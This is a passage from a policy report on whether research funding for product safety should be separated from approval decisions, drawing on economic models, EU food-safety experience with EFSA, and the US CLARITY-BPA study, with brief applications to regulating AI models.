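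One objection to telling the funder to count the firm's profit is that this gives the industry an argument to use on the funder, and perhaps influence over its staff. In the original example, a funder so captured that it counted only profit would choose r = 0.25, the same level as the approver that ignores profit. It would do more damage if the approver would permit the product without evidence. Research could then only reduce the firm's profit, so the captured funder would pay for none, and it would not have to falsify anything to protect the firm.

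Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, considers how to protect an agency from interest groups that try to influence its policy preferences. In the model, stronger ethics rules work better than compulsory disclosure. Withholding some information can also serve the public in the model, so an agency's silence is weak evidence of capture. A research funder's ethics rules could restrict gifts and limit staff moves to and from the companies whose products it studies.

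Another condition is that the funder studies what the approver needs to know. An approver that sets its own research budget at least knows which result would change its mind. A separate funder might not, and could pay for a study like the weak one in the software example, which left the decision unchanged whatever it found. Researchers who lose contact with the approver may also pursue questions that interest other scientists but are irrelevant to the permit.

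The approver could send the funder a list of questions and state in advance which answers would change its decision. But an approver that doesn't pay for the research will tend to ask too many questions, so the funder would need the right to decline requests. The approver would then sometimes have to decide without a study it wanted.

The funder also needs access to the product. A research body can buy or synthesise a pesticide, but a developer can keep an unreleased AI model on its own computers. The approver can refuse to consider an application unless the developer gives it access, but a research body has no such power of its own. In the worked example, suppose the approver always gets access and the funder pays only for studies it can carry out. The separate funder then produces more welfare only if it gets access to more than three quarters of the products, because 0.375 is three quarters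 of 0.5.

A law could let the approver withhold its permit until the funder has had access to the model. This would probably work, but the funder would then depend on the approver's willingness to use that power. An approver that already wanted to approve the model might see the funder's requests as a delay.

Finally, the funder must publish its results, and the approver must be required to respond to them. Otherwise the approver can ignore inconvenient findings unnoticed. Figueroa and colleagues assume that all research results become public. They expect that if firms could hide their results, the regulator would become more cautious and investigate or ban more often.

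Yet an approver can answer a study without changing its decision. If told that a product does $3 million of harm, it could truthfully reply that consumers would lose more than they gained. A duty to answer exposes a careless approver but doesn't change the approver's mandate. Publishing studies of AI models also carries a risk, because a full account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help people who want to do the same. The funder would have to publish a summary and give the details to the approver privately, which makes the approver's answer harder for outsiders to check.

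### When the applicant does the research

Approval systems often leave the research to the applicant. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this arrangement in *Research and the Approval Process* and ask how much power over the decision each party should have.

Their benchmark comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on a single person who both gathers evidence and decides whether to approve a product. Evidence arrives continuously at a constant cost, and the person keeps revising the probability that the product is good. In Wald's solution, the person approves the product once that probability reaches an upper standard, rejects it once the probability falls to a lower one, and keeps researching in between. Lowering the upper standard lets through more harmful products, and raising the lower one leads the person to reject more good ones.

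Henry and Ottaviani divide this person's work between two players. The applicant pays for the research, gains a fixed amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, and decides when to give up. The approver gains from a good product, loses from a bad one and ignores the applicant's profit. Both see all the results. Their ideal is a planner who controls both decisions and counts both sides' costs and benefits.

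| Arrangement | Evidence needed for approval | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant may apply only once | Lowest | Most | Fewest |
| The approver commits to a standard before research starts | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| The approver can keep asking for more | Highest | Fewest | Most |

An applicant with a single take-it-or-leave-it request stops researching as soon as the approver would just break even by saying yes. If a good product is worth 10 and a bad one −30, the approver breaks even when the product has a 75% chance of being good. Suppose that chance starts at 30% and research is free and instant. The applicant then wins approval 40% of the time, and a quarter of the approved products are harmful. The public gains nothing from the research, because the benefits of the good products (0.3 × 10) exactly cancel the losses from the bad ones (0.1 × 30).

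An approver that can keep asking for more evidence sets a higher standard, partly because it doesn't pay for the tests. The applicant then gives up earlier on products with some bad results. The approver can do better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard. The extra research the applicant is then willing to do outweighs the small loss from approving on less evidence. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides prefer this commitment to none.

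Which arrangement is best depends on how much research costs and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay is harmless, an approver that sets the standard reaches the ideal outcome, with no false approvals or false rejections. Once research costs more than a certain amount, giving the applicant a single request produces more total welfare than letting the approver commit to a standard. At first, this is because the single request leads to fewer false rejections, which outweighs the additional false approvals. When research costs still more, the approver's standard is too strict about both kinds of error, since it would be worth tolerating more false approvals to save on research. If delay does enough harm, the single request is better however much research costs.

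This result doesn't always justify leaving testing to developers. It assumes that both sides see all the evidence and that the approver can refuse a product it expects to do net harm. It also doesn't cover a public research funder, which would care whether the product was harmful and would not stop as soon as it had enough evidence for approval. But the approver could still encourage useful studies by announcing its standard in advance.

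The model by Tai adds a reason to put a tough agency between a political leader and a researcher with a stake in the decision. Although the leader can fully understand the research, the researcher will supply only enough accuracy to persuade whoever decides. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the leader values a correct approval at 1 and a correct refusal at 1.5. The leader will approve on favourable research that is at least 60% accurate. At exactly 60%, acting on the research is worth 0.75 on average, the same as refusing every product.

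An agency that values a correct refusal at 3 demands 75% accuracy. If the researcher doesn't give up, research of this quality is worth 0.94 to the leader. The leader can therefore gain by handing the decision to such an agency or by refusing to talk to the researcher directly. Tai suggests the FDA as a plausible example, because it may demand stronger evidence from drug companies than Congress would. Losing contact between researchers and decision-makers is therefore useful when the researchers want a permit, but harmful when they work for a neutral funder trying to answer the right question.

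### What happens to the firm's own safety research

A public research budget can also change what the firm does. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, the firm divides its resources between developing the product and investigating its harm. Investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The firm does no safety research if the law leads the regulator to make efficient decisions (Proposition 7).

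The firm gains nothing from evidence about its product's harm, for reasons that depend on the expected harm. If expected harm is below total surplus, an efficient regulator permits the product when nobody knows how harmful it is, so evidence can only bring the firm a fine or a ban. If expected harm is above total surplus, evidence could save the product from a ban, but the fines that make the regulator investigate efficiently would take all the firm's profit.

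Proposition 8 shows that the law can still get the firm to investigate if expected harm exceeds the consumers' benefit. The law can limit the fines and the regulator's research budget and let the regulator ban products without proof, so that the firm investigates to avoid a likely ban. If expected harm is lower than the consumers' benefit, no combination of these rules gets the firm to investigate. So the law can obtain efficient research from the firm or efficient decisions from the regulator, but not both.

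Figueroa and colleagues calculate the best compromise for a product with a total surplus of 2, half of which goes to consumers. The table shows the firm's research as the share of its resources that it spends on investigating harm, and the regulator's research as its chance of learning the harm.

| Expected harm | Firm's research, efficient | Firm's research, best compromise | Regulator's research, efficient | Regulator's research, best compromise |
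|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1.49 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 2.01 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 2.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

At moderate levels of harm, the firm's research isn't valuable enough to justify distorting the regulator's decisions, so the best rules do without it. The distortion becomes worthwhile at higher levels of harm. For the most harmful products, it means deliberately keeping the regulator less informed than it should be, so that the firm has more to fear from a ban.

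With a separate funder, the firm can still rely on public research instead of doing its own. In the earlier example with harm of 0 or 12, suppose the firm spends a share p of its resources on investigating, and each percentage point spent lowers the product's chance of success by one point and raises the chance of revealing the harm by one point. If the approver sets the public research budget at r = 0.25, the firm's best choice is p = 1/3. If the separate funder sets it at r = 0.5, the firm's best choice is p = 0, because it can rely on the public study.

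Expected welfare, accounting for the chance that the product fails, is then $0.61 million with the approver's smaller budget and $0.5 million with the funder's larger one, so separation lowers welfare. A funder that anticipated the firm's response and could commit to its budget in advance would choose r = 1/3. The firm would still spend a quarter of its resources on investigating, and welfare would rise to $0.625 million. The exact figures depend on the assumed trade-off between investigation and success, but the example shows that a funder has to consider what research its own spending will replace.

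Separation eases the conflict in Proposition 7 in one respect. For very harmful products, fines had to take all the firm's profit to motivate the regulator to do research. If another body decides on the research, fines only need to make the approver accept products that do more good than harm. With a harm of 3 and a consumer benefit of 2, a fine of 1 is enough. This takes half the firm's profit, so the firm still has some reason to show that its product belongs on the market.

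Competition may leave little private research for public research to displace. In a numerical example by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigating harm. When two firms compete for the whole market and luck has little effect on who wins, neither spends anything on it. When luck matters more, each spends about 29%, and the chance that at least one of them reveals the harm is about 50%. Public research would therefore displace the least private research when AI developers are in a close race that a small lead decides.

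### Other remedies

The worked example has several other possible remedies that do not require a new body. The table gives net welfare in millions of dollars and leaves out the firm's own research.

| Arrangement | Harm of 0 or 12 | Harm of 3 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver sets its own research budget | 0.375 | 0 |
| Separate funder that foresees the approver's decision | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approver that must spend 0.5 on research | 0.5 | −0.5 |
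| Approver told to count profit | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Approver that can fine the firm its whole profit | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Approver whose every refusal costs 2 in paperwork | −1.0 | −1.84 |

An earmarked budget requires the approver to spend a set sum on research. This is simpler than a separate funder and keeps the researchers close to the decision. But the legislature must choose the sum, and a sum that suits one product can be a waste for another. The approver also still chooses the studies, so it could spend the money on questions whose answers would not change its decision.

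Changing the approver's mandate looks better than separation in this table because it corrects both the research and the decision. It is the natural remedy if the legislature thinks the approver gives too little weight to profit or too much to harm. But a legislature may want a cautious approver, for instance because it distrusts estimates of the benefits. Separation lets it keep that approver and still commission more research, provided that good evidence can persuade the approver.

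A tougher mandate can also lead applicants to produce better evidence. Henry and Ottaviani consider an approver that counts everyone's gains but can only accept or reject a single request. If the product looks poor at the start, the applicant does just enough research for society to break even on approval, before counting the cost of the research. That cost is then a net loss. Society does better with a consumer-minded approver that sets a higher standard. This advantage disappears if the approver that counts everyone's gains can commit to a standard in advance.

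In the example, decision costs work only if they cost society nothing. Stephenson's remedy is to make the default choice, here refusal, more burdensome. The approver would have the right incentives if each refusal cost it $2 million, equal to the profit it ignores. But it would still refuse at least three quarters of products, and the paperwork would cost far more than the improvement in research was worth. A burden that officials feel but that uses few resources, such as having to defend a refusal in public, would do less damage.

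Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose mandatory beta testing, in which the developer first releases an AI system to a limited number of users. The regulator either permits full release at once or requires such a test. After a test, it decides whether the system may be released to everyone or must be withdrawn. The problem in their model is that the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and is more optimistic than society about how large that harm will be.

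A tax equal to the actual harm would correct the developer's incentives if the developer and the regulator had the same expectations. An optimistic developer expects to pay too little tax, so it releases too much. The regulator could adjust the tax for this optimism, but it can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its bill. If the regulator instead orders the test and decides on release itself, it doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs.

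The size of the test depends on a ratio, Λ, of the expected future gain from information to the net cost of giving one more person access now. If κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, N the population and α a measure of how informative small tests are, then the best number of test users is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

For instance, suppose κ is a tenth of the population and α is one half. If Λ is 0.1, the test should include a quarter of κ, or 2.5% of the population, and has a 50% chance of yielding information. An unregulated developer uses a higher Λ because it counts less of the harm, so when it tests at all, it tests on more people than the regulator would. When it sees little risk to itself, it skips the test and releases the model to everyone.

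Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a recent example of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks. Their remedy works only if the regulator can undo the release, which is impossible once the developer has published the model for anyone to copy. A test on a few users may also miss harm that appears only with wide or prolonged use.

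Under mandatory beta testing, the regulator controls both the evidence and the decision, and under the model's assumptions it weighs harm as society would. If it gave harm more weight, Λ would fall. Halving Λ to 0.05 would cut the test to a sixteenth of κ and the chance of learning anything to 25%. A cautious regulator would again have too little evidence, and a separate funder could not easily supply the rest, because a larger test would expose more people to the system that the regulator was reluctant to release.

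## Food safety in the European Union: a separate assessor without a research budget

Since 2002, European Union (EU) law has made one body responsible for assessing food risks and others responsible for deciding how to respond. The EU did not create a separate funder for research, and companies that want a product approved still supply most of the safety studies. Its experience is therefore direct evidence about separating assessment from decision-making, but only indirect evidence about separating research funding from approval.

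### The BSE crisis

British authorities first detected bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. On 20 March 1996, the British government announced a link between BSE and a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. The EU banned exports of British beef within days. By March 2011, 175 people in the United Kingdom and 49 elsewhere had contracted the human disease, according to *The REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law (Regulation (EC) No 178/2002)* (European Commission, 2018). Measures against BSE cost the EU budget a net €6.9 billion between 1996 and 2006.

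The EU already had scientific committees to advise the Commission and other committees of national officials to vote on its measures, so it formally separated assessment from management. Szawlowska's *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* recounts that, in practice, British officials sat on both the scientific and the political veterinary committees, under intense political pressure. A European Parliament inquiry found that national governments had read the scientists' warnings selectively and that scientists who thought the precautions inadequate had been obstructed. The inquiry also blamed secrecy, poor management inside the Commission and weak inspections, none of which a separate assessor would have fixed.

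In 1997 the Commission moved the scientific committees into its consumer protection department. They still had no budget and could not choose their own questions. With about 40 support staff, they struggled to keep up with requests. In 1999 fat contaminated with dioxin got into Belgian animal feed, which cost the Belgian economy an estimated €1.5–2 billion. The EU responded to the two crises with the General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, which set common rules for the whole food chain and created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The Commission later called the separation of risk assessment from risk management the law's "single biggest innovation" in a proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union (2018).

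The Parliament's inquiry had regretted that Europe had nothing like the American FDA, which both assesses products and decides on them. *The Creation of the European Food Authority* (Lafond, 2001) gives three reasons why the Commission didn't want EFSA to make decisions. Giving EFSA that power would dilute democratic accountability, split decisions from the inspections that the Commission also ran, and require a change to the EU treaties. At a ministerial meeting in March 2000, eight governments clearly favoured a sharp division between assessment and decisions. Only Luxembourg doubted that this was always feasible, and it wanted EFSA to take part in decisions on individual products.

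### From dossier to vote

EFSA answers scientific questions from the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament, and can also take up questions of its own. It has no laboratories and generates no new research, according to EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*. It does outsource tasks to national scientific bodies, on which it spent about €10 million of its €78.8 million budget in 2015. It also collects data on what Europeans eat and on contamination in the food chain, which help it estimate how much of a substance people consume, but the evidence on whether a new product is toxic comes mainly from the applicant.

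An application for a new feed additive shows how the company and EFSA divide the work. The company pays for the safety studies, mostly by hiring specialised laboratories. Industry estimates put the cost of a full dossier at €2–5 million for each major animal species. EFSA checks that the dossier is complete, and one of its scientific panels sets up a working group to draft an opinion. The group also considers published research and can ask the company for more data, which pauses the legal deadline. The panel then adopts the opinion by majority vote.

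EFSA's role ends with its assessment. The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a standing committee with a representative from each member state. The committee votes by qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their populations. If the committee doesn't reach a qualified majority, the draft can go to an appeal committee, where a qualified majority can overrule the Commission. If the appeal committee doesn't reach one either, the Commission decides.

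Some campaign groups want EFSA to take charge of the studies, with the applicant paying. The European Commission replied that companies should prove their products safe, and that EFSA would probably have to hire the same few laboratories the companies use. But even with the same laboratories, a public body would choose the questions and see every result. The Commission partly accepted this when it suggested that public authorities could help decide which studies an application needs, and could order their own in exceptional cases of serious doubt. The EU amended the law in 2019, partly in response to a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate.

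### Before and after 2002

The Commission's evaluation compared the EU's food system with the situation before 2002 but had little data. The EU had adopted the law without a detailed impact assessment and had set up no monitoring to measure its effects. The Commission therefore reconstructed the earlier situation mainly from its own policy papers of 1997 and 2000, along with other literature of the time. Those papers were part of the campaign for reform, so the Commission had reason to emphasize the old system's failures in them.

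The evaluation allows a rough comparison of output. The old committees produced 256 opinions between June 1997 and January 2000, or about 100 a year, while EFSA delivered 602 scientific outputs in 2015. EFSA had about eleven times as many staff, although those staff also did other work. The higher output does not necessarily mean that the opinions were better. EFSA also had more money and better data than the old committees, and it could choose some of its own questions, so any improvement may owe little to the separation itself.

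The evidence on quality is favourable. In 2014, every opinion in a random sample met EFSA's "fit for purpose" standard. Only 11 of more than 4,500 opinions conflicted with those of national assessors, and EFSA and its national counterparts resolved seven of these conflicts between themselves. But this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because national scientific bodies employ many of the experts who write EFSA's opinions. Experts from six member states held 69% of the places on EFSA's scientific committee and panels.

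An outside evaluation by Ludden, Godfrey and colleagues (2018), *The 3rd Independent External Evaluation of EFSA 2011-2016*, also found the advice was of high quality. It drew on 82 interviews, five case studies and a survey with more than 1,600 responses. But the evaluators could not measure EFSA's performance over time, because its indicators mostly counted outputs and had changed too much during the period.

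It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018) reports less salmonella, and that most food had either no pesticide residues or residues below the legal limits. New hygiene rules, traceability and inspections may explain much of this. The Commission acknowledged that it could not compile comprehensive data on food safety trends. Without such data, it could not estimate whether separation had reduced false approvals or false rejections.

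The Commission instead examined how often decision-makers had departed from EFSA's advice. It found that they had done so in "very few cases" and had given written reasons each time. This suggests that the advice influences decisions, but it doesn't show whether the advice led to better decisions than the old committees would have produced. The count may also miss applications on which the EU fails to act.

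Having a separate assessor did not automatically secure public trust either. Campaign groups object that EFSA relies on industry studies and that parts of them remain confidential. The Commission acknowledged that this had damaged public acceptance of EFSA's work. The latest EU-wide survey data it had on trust in food authorities dated from 2010, so it could not say whether trust had risen or fallen since. Separating the assessor does little to address the campaign groups' complaint, because it concerns who paid for the evidence.

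### Delay and the assessor's own budget

EFSA delivered 59% of its outputs on time in 2006 and 80% in 2014. It usually answers urgent requests within two weeks, but applications take much longer. The table gives the average length, in days, of EFSA's assessments between 2012 and 2014. The feed additive figures cover only some categories.

| Product | Without pauses for more data | With pauses |
|---|---|---|
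| Feed additives | 191 | 542 |
| Food contact materials | 399 | 583 |
| Nutrient sources | 389 | 502 |
| Food additives | 644 | 673 |

These pauses are one drawback of leaving research to the applicant. A company that misjudges what EFSA needs may have to run another study after the assessment has begun. Since 2012, EFSA has tried to reduce these delays by giving applicants more guidance before they apply, but some have persisted.

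The political stage adds more time. For novel foods, such as ingredients with no history of use in the EU, discussions in the standing committee took an average of 14 months. The whole process took an average of 36 months, and one application took 92 months. A study commissioned by ingredient makers estimated that a three-year wait cuts a company's annual return on its investment to 10.6%, and a five-year wait to 5.8%, compared with a usual target of 15–25%.

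EFSA has also had little control over its workload. Its budget grew sixfold between 2003 and 2015, but the EU kept passing laws that required more assessments without providing extra money or staff. Requests jumped from 568 in 2007 to 5,522 in 2008. In June 2015, EFSA had 295 overdue requests, nearly all about pesticides. In 2013, the Commission had considered charging applicants fees, but concluded that this would be unworkable across 19 laws and could damage EFSA's reputation for independence.

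Separate assessors can still depend on politicians for money. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* (Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson, 2020) reports that the European Parliament once withheld EFSA's budget over its experts' conflicts of interest, and that EFSA tightened its rules in response. Stricter rules can also exclude qualified experts. In one selection round, EFSA rejected 34 candidates who were good enough scientifically but failed its independence criteria. EFSA does not pay its outside experts for their time, and Ludden and colleagues considered this reliance on unpaid experts the most important threat to its future work.

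### Temporary measures that last

Under the General Food Law, precautionary measures are meant to be provisional, until there is better evidence. The EU has rarely used them. One example was its ban on bisphenol A in babies' feeding bottles.

Two provisional EU measures have lasted for many years. Since 1999, the EU has had provisional limits on pesticide residues in baby food, which it has reviewed several times and kept because the science was still uncertain. In 2003 it provisionally banned five growth hormones in livestock and permanently banned a sixth. Member states gave the Commission's consultants 23 examples of their own precautionary measures. Of these, 61% had lasted more than a year, a third had lasted more than five years, and governments had reviewed only about half.

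Research Pessimism, the effect Heyen and colleagues described, may help explain why such measures last. But the national examples are weak evidence for this, because governments cited continuing scientific uncertainty in only three of the 23. Governments may have adopted many of these measures for other reasons, in which case new studies would not have changed them.

A separate research funder could be especially useful where the uncertainty is real. A decision-maker that calls a measure provisional acknowledges that better evidence could change the decision. EFSA can report that a question remains open, but it does not run the experiments that might answer it.

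### Genetically modified crops

A separate assessment often does not settle whether a genetically modified (GM) crop is approved. According to Chatzopoulou and colleagues, in the great majority of cases EFSA gives a favourable opinion and the member states then fail to reach a qualified majority for or against approval. The appeal committee usually fails as well, so the decision returns to the Commission, which may face threats of legal action if it does nothing.

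The Commission's next step depends on the crop's intended use. It has authorised GM products for food and animal feed but has been far more reluctant to let farmers grow GM crops in Europe. The only crop it had authorised for cultivation in recent years, the Amflora potato, lost its authorisation in 2013, when an EU court ruled that the Commission had not sufficiently involved the member states in the standing committee. Chatzopoulou and colleagues attribute the potato's rejection to national politics rather than science. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned a procedural error. They have a stronger case when they describe the overall result as a moratorium in practice.

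EFSA's opinion therefore has most influence on imports for food and feed, where deadlock among governments leaves the decision to a Commission that generally follows the scientific advice. It has less influence on cultivation, because since 2015 the EU has allowed each member state to restrict or ban the growing of GM crops on its own territory, even after EU approval. Governments can now set different policies on cultivation without having to agree on one.

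More research on toxicity would probably not break the deadlock. A government that opposes GM crops to protect small farms or the countryside will vote the same way whatever the research finds, so the research, like the weak study of the software model, would have no value for the decision. Research on how GM crops affect farms and rural economies might be more useful, because it would address what the governments disagree about.

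The European Commission acknowledged that science alone cannot establish trust in a technology when larger social choices are at stake. It noted that EFSA cannot answer criticism about matters such as globalisation under its remit. Studying such matters would therefore require a wider mandate for EFSA or another body to do the work.

### Where to draw the line

The main argument for separation is that scientists should not have to adjust their findings to suit ministers or the beef industry. Ludden and colleagues judged that without EFSA, political interference would increase and advice would be less consistent. They could not test this against a comparable EU without EFSA, but the BSE inquiry supports the concern about interference.

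Lafond objects that the line between assessment and management is somewhat artificial. He cites a Commission memorandum on fisheries, in which scientists set a "safe" level for fish stocks. Choosing that level means deciding how much risk of collapse is acceptable, which is a political judgement. Lafond still considers EFSA a real step forward. He thinks the best protection against abuse is a procedure in which scientists publish all their opinions, including dissenting ones, and people affected by the decision can take part.

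Publishing an assessment doesn't prevent assessors from disagreeing. In 1999 the EU's scientific committees considered certain British beef safe enough to export again, but France's new food safety agency advised that some risk remained. The EU scientists examined the French opinion and did not change their own, and France continued to refuse the beef. Neither group's scientific advice could settle how much remaining risk the French public should accept.

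Critics also worry that assessors who are kept out of the decision may answer the wrong question. The Commission writes most of EFSA's questions, and several governments complained that nobody had consulted them about the wording, although they would later have to vote on the result. The Commission's evaluation suggested involving governments earlier while keeping the assessment separate. Ludden and colleagues reported that EFSA had introduced a formal way for decision-makers to say whether its advice met their needs.

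Chatzopoulou and colleagues would go further and involve member states in the assessment itself, as the European Medicines Agency does. Governments might then find it harder to reject an opinion that their nominees helped write. But this would also let governments influence the science, which was one of the problems in the BSE crisis. The medicines agency's calmer record is not clear evidence that its structure works better, because the public accepts genetic modification more readily in medicine than in food.

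Another criticism is that a separate assessor lets politicians avoid responsibility for their decisions. Lafond writes that politicians who always follow the scientists can look as if they are doing this, but those who depart from the advice risk losing public support. The EU partly answers this criticism by explaining in writing why it departs from advice. For example, EFSA gave a favourable opinion on a claim that glucose contributes to the body's energy metabolism, but the EU refused to let companies put the claim on food because it conflicted with accepted nutritional principles. EFSA had judged whether the claim was true, and politicians took responsibility for deciding whether it should appear on sugary food.

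Governments have also been able to avoid responsibility for decisions on GM crops by failing to agree and leaving the Commission to decide. By early 2018, the Commission had proposed changing the appeal committee's rules to give member states more reason to take a clear position.

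## Bisphenol A and mobile-phone radiation: research paid for by one American agency and used by another

In the United States, the FDA both assesses the chemicals in food packaging and decides whether companies may use them, whereas Europe gives these two jobs to separate bodies. But the FDA does not control all the research money. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) has its own budget for studying how chemicals and other exposures affect health. It also leads the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which coordinates toxicity testing across the federal health department. Neither body approves products. In two large projects, on the plastics chemical bisphenol A (BPA) and on mobile-phone radiation, they paid for animal studies, and the FDA then had to take a position on them. This arrangement comes closer to separating research funding from approval than the European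 food system does, although the FDA belongs to the same department as the NIEHS and is a member of the NTP.

Manufacturers use BPA to make hard plastics and the resins that line food cans, and small amounts pass into food. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By 2008, the standard tests that regulators rely on had found no effects of concern at low doses, while many university laboratories had reported various effects. An NTP review that year raised some concerns about the development of young animals. The FDA's scientific advisers recommended a new rodent study that would meet regulatory standards and address the concerns about hormones.

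### Who paid for CLARITY-BPA, and who ran it

NIEHS and the NTP then proposed CLARITY-BPA, the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity. It cost roughly $30 million, according to Michigan State University. Its "core" study was a guideline study, which follows internationally accepted procedures so that regulators can rely on the results. University researchers also examined siblings of the core study's rats for effects that guideline studies do not usually measure, such as changes in gene activity and behaviour.

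The National Toxicology Program (NTP) paid for the core study, according to Delclos, the FDA scientist who led it, in *Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA)*. NIEHS paid for the university studies. It invited proposals in 2010, and a panel it convened chose among them in 2011. According to Heindel, Newbold and colleagues (2015) in *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, FDA scientists checked only whether their laboratory had the space and staff for each project. They refused none of the panel's choices, though some projects had to shrink. NIEHS funded 13 applications, and the NTP's *CLARITY-BPA Program* lists 14 lead researchers.

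Although the research money was separate from the FDA, the approving agency, the FDA's own laboratory did much of the work. The National Center for Toxicological Research in Arkansas bred and dosed the rats, ran the core study and sent coded samples or live animals to the universities, whose researchers did not know which animals had received BPA. The centre's scientists also designed the core study with colleagues from NIEHS and advice from the rest of the consortium.

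NIEHS had made BPA research a priority, and Congress asked for a review of how it chose its grants. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *As Funding for BPA Research Increased, NIEHS Followed Its Peer Review Process* (2017) reported that NIEHS spent $186 million on BPA research between 2000 and 2015. Annual spending rose from $1.6 million to $29.7 million, although one $9 million grant inflated the last year's total. NIEHS had followed its rules, but it funded 14% of BPA grants ahead of better-scoring applications, compared with 4% of other grants. Nine of the 87 funded institutions received nearly half the money. The inspectors did not find bias, but they warned that passing over better-scoring applications too often in one field could look improper.

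One official had justified such a grant partly by saying it would study an effect of BPA that nobody had yet examined. This is a sensible reason to fund science, but the agency that approves products may not regard the new effect as harmful.

### The rats and the doses

The core study began in the summer of 2012, according to *Consortium-Based Science*. The FDA laboratory started with 600 male and 600 female rats for breeding. Staff gave BPA to the mothers through a feeding tube every day from the sixth day of pregnancy, and dosed the pups directly from the day after birth. Some offspring received BPA for up to two years. Others received it only until weaning at three weeks, to test whether early exposure did lasting damage.

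The five daily doses rose in tenfold steps from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The FDA estimated that people consume less than 1 microgram of BPA per kilogram a day. Each two-year BPA group had 46 to 50 rats of each sex, while most university projects had only 10 of each sex per group at each age.

The university researchers influenced the core study as well as their own projects. They argued for adding two doses of ethinyl oestradiol, a synthetic oestrogen, to check that the rats would respond to a hormone. The laboratory also made its own one-year groups smaller to free animals for the universities. But it couldn't put some rats on a high-fat diet, as researchers on one project had asked, or adapt its method of killing the animals to each experiment.

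It was hard to keep BPA away from the control rats. In an earlier 90-day study at the same laboratory, the controls absorbed roughly as much BPA as the lowest dose group was given. Delclos presumed that something similar had happened in CLARITY while some rats shared rooms with animals on a much higher dose of 250,000 micrograms. Leaving those rats out of the analysis made no discernible difference. The feed also contained traces of BPA, which gave every rat up to about 0.2 micrograms per kilogram a day.

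### What the two parts found

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the CLARITY-BPA Core Study* (2018) reports few effects of BPA. It concludes that BPA may have affected the female reproductive organs and the male pituitary gland at the highest dose, but it found no clear pattern of effects at lower doses. The higher dose of ethinyl oestradiol had several clear effects in females, including more mammary cancers, so the rats could respond to a hormone.

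Among females dosed with BPA only until weaning, 22% of those on the lowest dose developed malignant mammary tumours, compared with 6% of the controls. The NTP doubted that BPA was the cause, because neither higher doses nor lifelong dosing produced a similar increase. The laboratory had also tested each type of tissue damage without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, about one test in twenty would give a false positive even if BPA had no effect. But lenient tests are less likely to miss real harm, and a difference this large is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

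The university researchers reported more effects. NIEHS (2021) compared some of their results with those of the core study.

| Organ | Core study | University studies |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | No changes in tissue | Some structural changes, altered hormone receptors, limited effects on learning and memory |
| Mammary gland | More cancer at the lowest dose, which the NTP did not attribute to BPA | Altered development after low exposure but not after higher doses |
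| Prostate | No cancerous lesions | No cancer from BPA alone, but more after later oestrogen treatment, especially at 2.5 micrograms |

The mammary results show why the two groups disagreed. Toxicologists usually expect harm to increase with the dose, so an effect that appears only at the lowest dose looks like chance to them. Many hormone researchers expect some effects to appear at low doses and disappear at higher ones, so they think the tumours and the altered development support the same conclusion. But the university studies were small and measured many things, which also produces false positives, and a change in a receptor or a gene does not necessarily make an animal ill.

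The consortium published its combined report in October 2021, but the authors could not agree on what the two parts meant together. John Bucher, who had helped start the programme, thought the university results suggested that guideline studies may miss some hazards. All the members had agreed on a protocol for producing the data before the work began, but they had evidently not agreed on how to weigh them.

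### The FDA's early answer

The FDA responded on 23 February 2018, the day the NTP released a draft of the core study. In *Statement from Stephen Ostroff M.D., Deputy Commissioner for Foods and Veterinary Medicine*, Ostroff (2018) said that the FDA's initial review supported its existing view that the authorised uses of BPA were safe. He acknowledged that the mammary tumours might merit further research and promised a comprehensive review that would include the university data. Outside experts did not review the draft until April.

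The Endocrine Society (2018), which represents hormone researchers, called it premature to draw conclusions from one part of a two-part project. Yeager, in *FDA Report on BPA's Health Effects Raises Concerns*, quoted Gail Prins, who led the university work on the prostate, expressing disappointment. Their complaint about the timing was fair. If an approver announces its view with half the evidence still to come, outsiders have reason to suspect that the other half would not have changed that view. But the final core report reached much the same conclusion as the draft, so the FDA's haste does not show that it was wrong about the core study.

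The FDA had already removed some uses of BPA from its rules, including baby bottles in 2012 and infant formula packaging in 2013. It did so because manufacturers had abandoned those uses, without finding that they were unsafe. Both changes came before CLARITY's results, so the results did not prompt them.

### Europe's much lower limit

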